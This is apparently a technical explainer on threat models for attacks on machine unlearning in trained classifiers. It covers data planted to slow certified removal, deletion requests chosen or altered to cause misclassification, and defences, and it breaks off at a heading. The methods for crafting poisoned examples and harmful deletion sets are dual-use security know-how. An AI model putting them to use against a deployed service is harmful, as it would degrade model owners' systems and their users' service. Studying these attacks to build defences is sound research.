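# White-box and black-box threat models for attacks that exploit data deletion in trained classifiers

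## Deletion requests, unlearning and what an attacker may know

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on chosen examples. The model's owner does this when someone requests the deletion of particular examples. Anyone who can send a deletion request has some influence over the model, and researchers have described attackers who use it to lower the model's accuracy, to make deletion slow and computationally intensive, or to extract private data. Their success depends partly on what they know about the model at the start. A threat model is a statement of what security researchers assume an attacker wants, knows and can do.

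### Classifiers and deletion requests

Most of this research concerns classifiers, models that assign an input such as a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran et al., 2019) distinguishes a classifier's architecture from its parameters. In a neural network, the architecture consists of the layers, the computing units in each layer and the connections between units. The parameters are the numbers that training sets, chiefly a weight for each connection. Two models with the same architecture but different weights can give different predictions.

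Training searches for parameter values that give a small loss, which measures how far a prediction is from the correct label. Cross-entropy, a common loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. It is about 0.22 for a probability of 0.8 and about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. A training step subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters to reduce the loss. Training repeats this step many times, each time on a small random batch of examples.

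A classifier has parameters $\theta$ and training set $D$, and its loss on an example $z$ is $\ell(z,\theta)$. A deletion request specifies a forget set $D_f$, and the remaining examples form the retain set $D_r = D \setminus D_f$.

People can request deletion because Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives them a right to have their personal data erased, and other jurisdictions have similar rules. The duty to delete can also cover models trained on the data. *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) recounts that in 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the storage application Ever delete its users' data and the models it had trained on that data.

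### Exact unlearning

The plainest way to honour a request is to discard the model and train a new one on the retain set. Training involves chance, however. The starting weights and the order of the batches are random, so two runs on identical data end with different parameters, and nobody can demand that an unlearned model match a retrained one number for number. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore compare distributions. Unlearning is exact when the models it produces follow the same distribution as models that never saw the deleted data. Zhao, Qian and colleagues, in *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting*, write the condition, in slightly different symbols, as

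$$A(D_r) \overset{d}{=} U\big(D, A(D), D_f\big),$$

where $A$ is the learning algorithm, $U$ the unlearning algorithm, and the sign between the two sides means "has the same distribution as".

Retraining meets this condition, but few owners have the computing resources to do it for every request. Hu and colleagues cite a figure of 34 days on 1,024 specialised processors to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a faster way to get the same guarantee, called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The owner splits the training data into $S$ shards, trains a separate model on each with no exchange of information between them, and combines their predictions by vote. Each example is in one shard, so deleting it requires retraining only one of the $S$ models. Within a shard, the owner adds the data in $R$ successive slices and saves the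 parameters before each one, so that retraining can restart from the last saved state that predates the deleted example. For a single request, the best case is an example in the last slice, which reduces retraining by a factor of $(R+1)S/2$, or 510 with 20 shards of 50 slices.

Measured gains are far smaller, because several requests fall on several shards. Eight requests placed at random among 20 shards touch between six and seven of them on average. With 20 shards and 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues measured a speed-up of 4.63 times for eight requests on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times for 18 requests on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Results were worse on ImageNet, a much harder dataset with 1,000 classes. The speed-up for 39 requests was only 1.36 times, and the share of images whose correct class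 was among the five best guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points, because each model had seen so little data. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the accuracy loss on such tasks to about two points.

The savings also vanish as deletions accumulate. Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, calculate that 150 deleted examples are enough to affect all 20 shards. (If the examples fall at random, the expected number of untouched shards is $20 \times 0.95^{150}$, or about 0.01.) SISA is still being developed, however; *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) adapts it to remove whole classes.

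Exact unlearning provides a guarantee to the person whose data are removed from the model. It does not protect the model's owner from a harmful selection of deletions, because retraining from scratch on the same retain set would cause the same harm. Zhao and colleagues included SISA, an exact method, among the procedures they attacked. The definition also does not limit how long a deletion may take or cover requests to delete data the model was never trained on, and other attacks exploit these two gaps.

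### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning skips the retraining and edits the existing parameters. Its usual formal standard comes from differential privacy, a technique for bounding how much one person's record can affect a published result. For every set $E$ of possible models, the unlearning algorithm must satisfy

$$P\big(U(D, A(D), D_f) \in E\big) \le e^{\epsilon}\, P\big(A(D_r) \in E\big) + \delta.$$

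Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2021), in *Hard to Forget*, also require the inequality to hold with the two probabilities swapped. Setting $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ to zero gives exact unlearning again, while $\epsilon = 0.1$ with $\delta = 0$ lets the probabilities differ by a factor of up to about 1.1. Methods with a proof of this kind are called certified. Shafi K.P., Nicolazzo and colleagues, in *How secure is forgetting?*, contrast them with empirical methods, which are supported only by experiments. Warnecke and colleagues give proofs for models such as logistic regression, which have a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point. For deep networks, they report measurements instead of proofs.

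The cheapest update takes one step up the gradient of the forget set. Let $\theta^*$ be the trained parameters and $\theta_u$ the unlearned ones. For plain deletion, the first-order update of Warnecke and colleagues reads

$$\theta_u = \theta^* + \tau \sum_{z \in D_f} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(z, \theta^*).$$

Training lowered the loss on these examples, and the update partly reverses this by raising it. The owner needs only the examples to be deleted and one gradient for each. The difficulty is choosing the unlearning rate $\tau$, which sets the step size. The formula does not fix its value, so the owner has to tune it against some test of whether the data's influence is gone. Warnecke and colleagues also use this scheme to correct examples, adding the gradient of the old version and subtracting that of the new one. Accepting corrections matters for security because it lets the person requesting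 them supply new content to the system.

The second-order update replaces the rate with information about the shape of the loss:

$$\theta_u = \theta^* + H^{-1} \sum_{z \in D_f} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(z, \theta^*).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. At the end of training the total gradient is zero, so removing the forget set leaves a gradient equal to minus that of the forget set. Newton's method estimates where the new minimum lies by dividing this gradient by the curvature. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ does this division, making the step longer in directions where the loss is nearly flat and shorter where it curves steeply. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019) uses one such Newton step to remove data from linear models, and adds random noise to the training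 objective to mask the remaining error.

Using curvature takes a lot of computation and memory in large models. For $p$ parameters and $n$ examples, the Hessian has $p^2$ entries, and computing and inverting it takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations. Warnecke and colleagues did this in under a second for a linear model of about 2,000 parameters. For a recurrent neural network of 3.3 million parameters, the full Hessian would have about eleven trillion entries, so they approximated the inverse and finished in under 30 seconds, with weaker guarantees. *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* (2025) still treats storing and inverting a large Hessian as impractical. *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (2026) addresses another weakness, the errors that build up when an owner applies successive Hessian updates.

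Gradient ascent on the forget set repeats the uphill step and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \nabla_\theta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$ is the loss on the forget set and $\eta$ the step size. With a single step this is essentially the first-order update. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearn and Burn*, made one pass over the forget set in batches of 128, so any smaller forget set received exactly one step. With more steps a new problem appears. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, and the parameters can go on climbing long after the model has lost the examples in question, at the cost of its accuracy on everything else. Two common variants add a restraint. One minimises the loss on the retain set at the same time; the other penalises any departure from the original model's predicted probabilities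 on the retain set.

A toy case makes the differences visible. Suppose the model is a single number $\theta$, fitted to the data 1, 2 and 6 by minimising half the sum of squared distances. Training yields the mean, 3. After deletion of the 6, retraining would yield 1.5. At $\theta = 3$ the gradient of the deleted point is −3 and the Hessian is 3, so the second-order update lands on 2. The first-order update with $\tau = 0.1$ lands on 2.7. Gradient ascent with the same step size reaches about 1.61 after four steps and 1.17 after five, and from there it moves ever further from the right answer. (A Newton step that used the curvature of the two retained points alone would hit 1.5 exactly.)

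Approximate methods matter most for the study of attacks because owners have the strongest reasons to use them. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) notes in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* that researchers have come to favour them because they need less computation and give better accuracy. Hu and colleagues add that a company hosting somebody else's model may not have the training data, which rules out retraining. Each of the formulas above uses the gradients of the forget set, so anyone who picks or alters that set influences the direction in which the parameters move.

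### Knowledge and capability

To exploit data deletion, an attacker has to predict how a given request will change the model. Five kinds of knowledge help, and an attacker may have any of them without the others.

An attacker who knows the architecture can build and train a similar model. An attacker who knows the parameters can compute the gradients in the update formulas instead of guessing them. Anyone entitled to request a deletion has normally contributed some of the training examples and knows those, which is how Huang and colleagues justify assuming partial access to the training data. Knowing other people's examples is a much stronger assumption. The strongest attacker in Marchant and colleagues' study can read every honest user's data, while the weaker one has to collect substitute data from the same or a similar source.

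Knowledge of the learning and unlearning algorithms is separate from knowledge of the model's weights. An attacker might know every weight of a classifier but not whether its owner deletes data by retraining a shard, by a Newton step or by gradient ascent. The attacker may also see the model's responses before the deletion, after it or both, as labels alone, full lists of probabilities or loss values. Seeing responses from both times matters for privacy because the difference between them can reveal what was deleted.

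An attacker who has the architecture, parameters, training data and unlearning algorithm can simulate a deletion on a private copy of the model and observe its responses before and after, without sending any requests. The only limit is randomness. Even in the setting where Marchant and colleagues give the attacker the most knowledge, the attacker does not know the random coefficients that the owner added to the training objective.

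Threat models also differ in what the attacker can do, apart from what it knows. Possible actions include choosing which examples to delete, altering the content of a request, and planting data before training begins. In the main setting of Zhao and colleagues, the attacker has complete information about the system but can only select deletions from the training examples within its reach. It cannot otherwise change the training data or alter inputs at test time. In their second setting, where requests arrive one by one, the attacker owns no training data and instead tampers with the requests, for instance by turning an instruction to delete an example into one to modify it.

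In *ReVeil* (2025), by contrast, the attacker needs no access to the provider's model to produce the attack data. Before training, the attacker contributes harmful examples and camouflage examples that suppress their effect, then later requests deletion of the camouflage. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) assumes a similar attacker, who trains stand-in models offline to imitate the victim's training and unlearning but cannot interfere with either. An attacker who knows less is thus not always weaker. Being able to plant data before training may well be more useful than seeing the weights, and a threat model that lists only the attacker's knowledge omits this ability.

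### White-box, grey-box and black-box

Researchers usually describe the attacker's knowledge with one of three labels. They agree fairly well on what each label means for knowledge of the architecture and parameters, but much less on what else the attacker is assumed to know.

| What the attacker may know | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Known | Usually known | Unknown |
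| Parameters | Known | Usually unknown | Unknown |
| Training data | Some or all of it | Often only similar data | Ranges from none to some |
| Learning and unlearning algorithms | Usually known | Usually known | Known in some studies |
| The model's responses | Attacker can compute them | Varies | None, predictions or loss values |

The first two rows follow the definitions in *PACOL* (2023), a study of attacks on models that learn a series of tasks. The grey-box attacker does not know the model's parameters, and the black-box attacker does not know its architecture either. Both receive examples sampled from the task under attack, so even the black-box attacker knows something about the data.

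White-box studies differ mainly in the third row. Zhao and colleagues assume complete information as a worst case. Huang and colleagues use "white-box" to mean that the attacker can run back-propagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, through the model, and they assume access to only part of the training data. Marchant and colleagues also give the attacker the data of all honest users. The meaning of "grey-box" varies too. Marchant and colleagues use it for an attacker with the architecture and substitute data, whereas the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024), summarising an attack that uses camouflage examples, applies it to an attacker with access to the architecture and the gradients. A white-box attacker wants the parameters largely to compute the trained model's gradients, so the second attacker is considerably closer to white-box than the first.

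Papers differ most in what they mean by "black-box". Zhao and colleagues use it to mean that the attacker has no prior knowledge of the trained model. Their attacker does not need to query the model either. Instead, the attacker trains a substitute model, works out which deletions would harm it, and relies on the same deletions harming the target. The attacker still has real training examples to choose from.

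Hu and colleagues use "black-box" to describe the access an ordinary customer of an online prediction service has. The customer cannot see the model's architecture or weights and knows only the training examples they contributed, but can submit inputs and receive predictions. An attacker with this access can repeatedly make small changes to an image, see how the prediction changes, and use the results to decide what to put in a deletion request.

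For Huang and colleagues, a black-box attacker can query the model's loss on any examples but cannot see the weights or the architecture. A prediction service that returned the full list of probabilities would come close to allowing this, since the cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, but a service that returned only labels would not. The attacker also needs the loss on the retain set after the owner has unlearned a trial version of the forget set, and needs many such values to estimate which changes to the request do the most damage. Without the parameters, the attacker cannot run these trials on a private copy and must get the results from someone else, and few real services would let a customer test deletions repeatedly. In the main experiments, this attacker also knows the unlearning algorithm and holds some of the training data, though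 Huang and colleagues test each of these assumptions separately.

Two black-box results may therefore describe attackers with very different resources. If an attacker who can measure the loss after each trial deletion succeeds, that is no evidence that an attacker who never sees the model's outputs could succeed too. An attack that works without those outputs may also fail for a customer of a prediction service, because it may rely on training data that the customer lacks.

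## An attack that makes deletion slow and costly

Approximate unlearning saves computation only while it avoids retraining. Some certified methods keep a running bound on their accumulated error and retrain from scratch when it grows too large, so an attacker who can inflate the bound can force the owner to retrain more often. Marchant and colleagues showed how to do this in a 2022 AAAI paper. Their attacker contributes slightly altered training examples, waits for the owner to train a model on them, and then asks for their deletion. The attacker aims to make the owner do more computation, and the model's accuracy hardly changes.

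### Certified removal and its retraining trigger

The attack targets the method of *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, which works for linear classifiers such as logistic regression. These compute a score by multiplying each input feature by a weight and adding up the results. The owner trains the classifier by minimising

$$L_b(\theta) = \sum_{z \in D}\Big(\ell(z,\theta) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2\Big) + b^\top\theta.$$

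The term with $\lambda$, called regularisation, penalises large weights and so limits how far any one example can move them. The last term adds noise through $b$, a list of random numbers, one for each weight, that the owner draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. These numbers shift the trained weights by an amount that outsiders cannot predict.

To delete an example, the owner applies the second-order update, a single Newton step $\Delta\theta$. The curvature of the logistic loss varies, so the step slightly misses the new minimum and leaves a small gradient. The direction of this leftover gradient can reveal information about the deleted example. The noise hides this information if the gradient is small enough.

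The owner therefore tracks an upper bound $\beta$ on the size of the leftover gradient. It starts at zero and grows with each deletion:

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta + \gamma\,\|X\|\,\|\Delta\theta\|\,\|X\Delta\theta\|.$$

Here $X$ contains the features of the remaining examples, one example per row, and $\|X\|$ is the largest factor by which $X$ can stretch a vector. The constant $\gamma$ limits how fast the curvature can change, and equals 1/4 for logistic regression. Because $\Delta\theta$ appears twice, a step twice as long adds four times as much to the bound. The owner retrains from scratch, with fresh noise and $\beta$ reset to zero, once $\beta$ exceeds

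$$\beta_{\text{trigger}} = \frac{\sigma\epsilon}{\sqrt{2\ln\big(3/(2\delta)\big)}}.$$

Marchant and colleagues set $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-4}$. With $\sigma = 10$, the trigger is $10/\sqrt{2\ln 15{,}000} \approx 10/4.39 \approx 2.28$, and with $\sigma = 1$ it is about 0.228. More noise allows more error before retraining. The formula does not contain $\lambda$, but stronger regularisation shortens the Newton steps, so $\beta$ grows more slowly.

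An owner could avoid the attack by using a bound that holds for every possible example, since no choice of data would affect it. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* derives such a bound, which for logistic regression is $1/(\lambda^2(n-1))$ per deletion. With 12,000 examples and $\lambda = 0.001$, the bound is about 83, far above the trigger of 2.28, so the owner would have to retrain at every request. The method is practical only because it measures the actual step for each deletion, which makes the running time depend on the data.

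Ordinary training examples already differ greatly in how much the model must change to remove them. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* found that, in a model that tells handwritten 3s from 8s, removing oddly shaped digits required the largest updates and removing typical ones the smallest. The attacker tries to produce images that affect the model as strongly as the odd digits but still look normal.

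### What the attacker knows and plants

Marchant and colleagues tested a white-box and a grey-box attacker. Both control one or more user accounts, possibly fake ones, and can request the deletion of their own data. Before training, both change the features of that data, such as the pixels of an image, but not the labels. The changes must be small because Marchant and colleagues assume that the owner checks that values are in the valid range and inspects some examples by hand.

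In the main experiments, the changes to one example can total at most $d/20$, where $d$ is the number of features. A 28 by 28 pixel image has 784 features with values from 0 to 1, so the limit is 39.2. That is enough to turn 39 black pixels white, or to change many more pixels slightly.

The white-box attacker has the honest users' data, the architecture and the model's state, except for the noise $b$. Marchant and colleagues concede that this assumption may be overly pessimistic. The grey-box attacker has only the architecture and substitute data. Both attackers design their examples for an owner who uses this particular learning and unlearning procedure.

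### Designing the planted examples

The attacker has to solve an optimisation problem with two levels. At the outer level, the attacker chooses the planted examples $D_p$ to maximise the cost $C$ of deleting them. The cost depends on the trained model, however, and the model depends on the planted examples. The inner level is therefore the owner's training run on $D_p$ together with the honest users' data $D_c$:

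$$\max_{D_p}\; C(\hat\theta, D_p) \quad\text{where}\quad \hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta;\, D_c \cup D_p).$$

$L$ is the training objective without the noise term, which the attacker leaves out because it averages zero.

Marchant and colleagues find approximate solutions with projected gradient descent. The attacker starts from clean examples and calculates how changing each pixel would affect the computation needed for deletion. The attacker then changes the pixels slightly in the direction that increases this computation, and replaces any image outside the permitted limits with the nearest one within them. Ten rounds were enough for good results. The gradient has to include each pixel's effect on the trained model, which the attacker can calculate using the implicit function theorem, a result from calculus, without differentiating through every training step.

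The natural choice for $C$ is the amount that the deletion adds to $\beta$, but computing it is slow because it involves all the remaining training data. An estimate that uses only the length of the Newton step takes less computation, and one that uses the length of the planted examples' gradient takes even less because it does not require the Hessian. The attacker can also ignore the planted examples' effect on the trained model and use a model trained on $D_c$ alone.

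These shortcuts weaken the attack only a little. Marchant and colleagues measured the retrain interval, the number of deletions the owner completes with fast updates before the first full retraining. In their standard setting, it was about 132 for unaltered examples. The full calculation reduced it to 6.96 and took 39.2 seconds. Using the step length and ignoring the planted examples' effect on the model reduced it to 8.15 and took 8.72 seconds. Using the gradient length with the same simplification reduced it to 19.21 and took 3.54 seconds. Most of the other experiments use the 8.72-second version.

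### How much more often the owner retrains

Most of the tests use Binary-MNIST, the 3s and 8s from the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. The owner trains a logistic regression model, and the attacker then asks the owner to delete the planted examples one at a time. The figures below are averages over 100 runs.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Regularisation $\lambda$ | Accuracy without attack | Retrain interval, unaltered examples | Retrain interval, planted examples |
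|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 96.2% | 3.58 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 96.8% | 5.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 95.8% | 16.4 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 92.6% | 188 | 48.4 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 91.9% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 93.2% | 9.32 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 95.4% | 132 | 8.15 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 92.6% | 1,640 | 512 |

At noise 1 and regularisation 0.001, the attack cuts the interval from 16.4 requests to 0.22, so the first planted deletion triggers retraining in most runs. Raising the regularisation to 0.01 lengthens the interval to 188 requests without an attack and 48.4 with one. The owner can then complete more fast deletions under attack than the weaker setting allows in normal use, but loses about three percentage points of accuracy. The planted examples changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points, so an owner who monitored only accuracy would be unlikely to notice them.

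The attacker needed few planted examples in most settings, such as 5 at noise 1 and regularisation 0.001, and 20 at noise 10 and the same regularisation. Marchant and colleagues state that planted examples always made up less than 1% of the training set, but the setting with the longest intervals required 600, about 5% of the roughly 12,000 training images of 3s and 8s in MNIST.

The size of the permitted changes matters more. When changes were limited to a tenth of the usual amount, about four pixels' worth, the interval at noise 10 and regularisation 0.001 fell only from 131 to 72.3. Without a limit, it fell to 3.54, but the images no longer looked like digits. On other datasets, the attack reduced the interval from 71.6 to 18.5 for all ten MNIST digits, from 119 to 38.9 for pictures of clothing, and from 42.2 to 8.95 for sensor recordings of human movement.

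The retrain interval counts only the requests before the first retraining. To measure the effect over a longer period, Marchant and colleagues planted 500 examples and deleted them all. At noise 10 and regularisation 0.001, the share of deletions that triggered retraining rose from 0.656% to 7.69%. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* reports 0.04 seconds for a fast update and 15.6 seconds for training on the same 3-against-8 task. These figures give a rough average of 0.14 seconds per deletion without the attack and 1.24 seconds with it. Deletion therefore takes almost nine times as long under attack, but still only about a twelfth of the time needed to retrain at every request. At noise 1, where the share rose from 5.65% to 53.6%, the average would be more than half the time needed to retrain at every request.

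The added computation is small in absolute terms, since retraining such a model takes seconds. The experiments show how much of the saving an attacker can remove, but the financial damage would depend on the size of the model. Some of the extra retraining is probably unnecessary for privacy, because the attacker inflates an upper bound on the leftover gradient, and *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* found that the real gradient was far smaller than the bound. A tighter bound would let the owner retrain less often without weakening the guarantee.

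### The grey-box attacker does equally well

In the grey-box test, the attacker had no access to the training images, so it trained a substitute model on MNIST's separate test images and used the same images as starting points for the planted examples.

| | White-box | Grey-box |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain interval, MNIST | 18.5 | 19.0 |
| Retrain interval, Binary-MNIST | 8.15 | 7.88 |
| Deletions that trigger retraining, MNIST | 4.43% | 4.63% |
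| Deletions that trigger retraining, Binary-MNIST | 7.69% | 7.90% |

A shorter interval or a higher percentage means a stronger attack, so the grey-box attacker did slightly better in three of the four comparisons. The differences are too small to matter, and the two tests were not quite identical because the white-box attacker replaced some training examples while the grey-box attacker added new ones.

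The result is less surprising given when the attacker acts. The attacker has to prepare the planted examples before the owner trains on them, when the final weights do not yet exist. Even the white-box attacker has to predict those weights by training a model, which in the standard setting used the honest users' data. The two attackers therefore differed mainly in the data they trained on. Regularised logistic regression has only one minimum, so similar data lead to similar weights.

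The test images come from the same collection as the training images, so they are about the best substitute an attacker could have. Marchant and colleagues did not test data from a different source or an attacker who did not know the architecture. Hu and colleagues argue that the attack would not work against an online prediction service because a customer lacks the necessary resources. The grey-box results weaken part of this argument, since they suggest that an attacker may not need the weights or the honest users' data. But they don't show whether a customer could carry out the attack without knowing the type of model and the deletion procedure.

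### Defences and later certified methods

The owner can regularise the model more or train it on more data to make it less sensitive to single examples, although too much regularisation lowers accuracy. The owner can also exclude examples that have a large influence on the model. Marchant and colleagues point out that some honest examples also have a large influence, and that small changes to clean examples are hard to detect.

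*Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) suggests reducing the error by taking a second Newton step. For a fixed number of deletions from a model with $p$ parameters, the error shrinks in proportion to $p^{-0.5}$ after one step and $p^{-1.5}$ after two. The second step could delay retraining considerably in large linear models, though the owner's running time would still depend on the data if a retraining trigger remained.

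An attacker cannot slow down a deletion method that always takes the same time. Linear regression and a few other simple models allow exact deletion by a fixed calculation, and Marchant and colleagues consider them immune to the attack. In 2021, they knew of no certified deletion method for deep networks. Some uncertified methods ran for a fixed number of steps, but Marchant and colleagues warned that planted examples might then prevent proper deletion or leave the model in an unpredictable state.

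Researchers have since developed certified methods for deep networks, and *SoK* (2026), an overview of the field, describes several based on noisy training steps. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) limits the size of either the gradients or the parameters and adds noise at each step, until the starting model has little influence on the result. The method does not require a bowl-shaped loss. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) explains that, in the version that limits the parameters, a theorem determines the number of noisy steps needed for the chosen $\epsilon$ and $\delta$. The owner then trains normally on the retain set until a fixed budget of steps runs out, so planted examples cannot prolong the deletion.

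The fixed number of steps may be large, however. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) gives a thought experiment about methods whose guarantee holds for any starting model. If such a method reliably produced an accurate model in a fixed number of steps, it would also do so from an untrained model. It would then be a training method itself, and could hardly be much faster than retraining. The argument assumes that a slightly less reliable model takes about as long to train as the original, and the paper describes the result as a tension rather than a proof of impossibility. If the argument is right, an owner might escape the slow-down attack only by doing almost as much computation at every deletion as retraining would require.

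*Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) also fixes the number of steps, but adjusts the noise to the influence of the example being deleted. A planted example with an unusually large influence would require more noise, so an attacker might lower the model's accuracy instead of slowing the deletion.

Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2024) respond to Marchant and colleagues in *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*. They show that the usual approach, which removes the data and continues optimising the trained model, can take longer than retraining, even for a single sufficiently unusual example. They instead train the model with a robust form of gradient descent, so that unlearning has a good starting point whatever data is deleted. They prove that deletion then takes near-linear time, and describe the method as provably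 robust against the slow-down attack. The proof requires a loss with a single lowest point, which excludes most deep networks.

Another defense is to hide which examples are slow to delete. In *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics*, Tavory, Gade and colleagues (2026) train the fixed part of a model on a small, secret random sample and store the rest of the data as running totals. Most examples can be deleted by subtracting them from the totals. The model must be fully rebuilt only if the deleted example belongs to the secret sample, which contained 0.5% of the data in their tests. Because the attacker cannot tell which examples are in the sample, they can cause more rebuilds only by sending more deletion requests.

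The owner can also keep several copies with different secret samples, so one can serve customers while another is rebuilt. Tavory and colleagues state that with three copies, an attacker would need more than 1,300 simultaneous deletions for a 1% chance of disabling all of them. Their formula, $(1-(1-\rho)^B)^3$ for $B$ deletions and a secret share $\rho$, gives only 49. The protection against large batches is therefore much weaker than they claim, although the attacker still gains nothing from designing the examples carefully.

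Exact deletion methods that divide the data into shards are still vulnerable to this attack. *IDSISA* (2026) presents a faster variant of SISA that saves time on isolated requests, and also tests it on a hostile sequence of eight requests aimed at particular classes. Two of the eight forced the owner to retrain all ten shards, which took as much work as ordinary SISA, and five caused retraining to spread to more shards to some extent. The attacker only had to choose what to delete, without planting any altered examples.

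## Choosing which training examples to delete

An attacker can also do harm without planting any data, by choosing which training examples the owner is asked to delete. Zhao and colleagues study this kind of attacker in a 2023 NeurIPS paper. Each request concerns a genuine example and the owner carries it out correctly, but removing that particular set of examples damages the model.

A small example shows how a correct deletion can cause an error. Three training examples of class A lie on a line at 0, 2 and 4, and three of class B lie at 8, 10 and 12. The attacker wants a test point at 6.4, which belongs to class B, to be labelled A. A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the closest training example. At first the closest is 8, at a distance of 1.6, so the label is B. After the owner deletes 8, the closest is 4, at a distance of 2.4, and the label changes to A. A classifier retrained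 without the example at 8 would also label the point A.

With six examples, the attacker can try every possible deletion. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, and there are about $2.7 \times 10^{40}$ ways to choose ten of them, so the attacker needs an efficient way to search. An earlier version of the attack avoided this problem by altering examples instead of deleting them.

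### An earlier attack through small corrections

Earlier in 2023, Qian, Zhao and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, described an attacker who poses as a user with faulty data and asks the owner to replace some training images with corrected versions. Each pixel in these versions differs from the original by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. Pixel values can change gradually, so the attacker can use gradient descent. The attacker applies the unlearning update for the current corrections to a private copy of the model, measures how far the copy's prediction for the test image is from the desired wrong label, and adjusts the pixels of the corrected images to reduce that distance.

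In the main tests, the attacker tried to make the model label bird photographs as dogs. When the attacker could alter 6% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the attack succeeded in about 76% of attempts against the first-order update. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect. Against SISA with five shards, the attacker altered images in three shards, just enough to win the vote, and succeeded in 75% of attempts with 6% of the images and 97.5% with 10%. Retraining offers no protection because the altered images stay in the training data and the new models learn from them.

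The attack also leaves evidence in the gradients of the training examples. Qian and colleagues propose a defence that computes every example's gradient after the update, looks for examples whose gradients differ from those of their class, and unlearns them. This reduced the attack's success to 5% or less in every reported test. The defence raised accuracy from about 62% to between 71% and 74% with SISA, but lowered it from 88.6% to 82.7% on a small set of dog and fish images, with 4% of the examples altered and the first-order update.

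Deleting a whole example leaves no altered example for a defence to find. Qian and colleagues mentioned that their method could be extended to deleting whole examples, and Zhao and colleagues later developed this version of the attack.

### Turning a yes-or-no choice into a gradual one

The attacker has access to a pool of $P$ training examples, $D_t \subset D$. For each example $z_p$ in the pool, a variable $\omega_p$ equals 1 if the attacker requests its deletion and 0 if not. The attacker looks for the values that minimise

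$$L_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta_u(\omega_1,\dots,\omega_P)\big),$$

where $\theta_u$ contains the parameters after unlearning. In a targeted attack, $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the highest score the model gives to any other label minus its score for the attacker's label. It counts as zero once the attacker's label has the highest score.

Gradient descent needs variables that can change by small amounts, and a yes-or-no variable cannot. Zhao and colleagues therefore let $\omega_p$ take any value from 0 to 1 and pass it through a steep S-shaped curve:

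$$s(\omega_p) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\varphi(2\omega_p-1)\big)}.$$

The constant $\varphi$ sets the steepness. With $\varphi = 10$, a value of 0.4 becomes 0.12, 0.6 becomes 0.88 and 0.9 becomes 0.9997, so most values end up close to a clear no or yes. For whole deletions, the second-order update then reads

$$\theta_u = \theta^* + H^{-1}\sum_{p=1}^{P} s(\omega_p)\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z_p,\theta^*).$$

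Every example in the pool contributes to the update in proportion to $s(\omega_p)$. The attacker adjusts all the variables together, then requests deletion of every example whose $\omega_p$ is at least 0.5.

The chain rule gives the effect of each variable on the attacker's loss:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \omega_p} = 2\varphi\, s(\omega_p)\big(1-s(\omega_p)\big)\;\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_u)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z_p,\theta^*).$$

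The product at the end estimates how deleting $z_p$ would change the attacker's loss. If the product is negative, the deletion helps the attacker, and gradient descent increases $\omega_p$. The factor $s(1-s)$ is close to zero when $s$ is close to 0 or 1, so a variable that has moved to one end hardly changes afterwards. A very steep curve gives clearer decisions but may settle some of them too early.

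This calculation requires the trained parameters, the gradients of the examples in the pool and the curvature of the training loss. A white-box attacker can obtain all three because they have complete information about the system.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on the influence of a forget set. It applies to losses that change at a rate of at most $L$ and curve upwards everywhere by at least $M$. With $N$ training examples, retraining without $D_f$ moves the best parameters by no more than

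$$\frac{2L}{M}\cdot\frac{|D_f|}{N}.$$

Deleting 1% of the data can move the model's parameters by at most $0.02L/M$. Stronger regularisation increases $M$ and tightens this bound. Deep networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, so it does not guarantee this bound for them.

*Challenging Forgets* also selects training examples to delete, but its purpose is to test unlearning methods. It searches for the forget set whose influence is hardest to remove.

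### Success with full knowledge of the model

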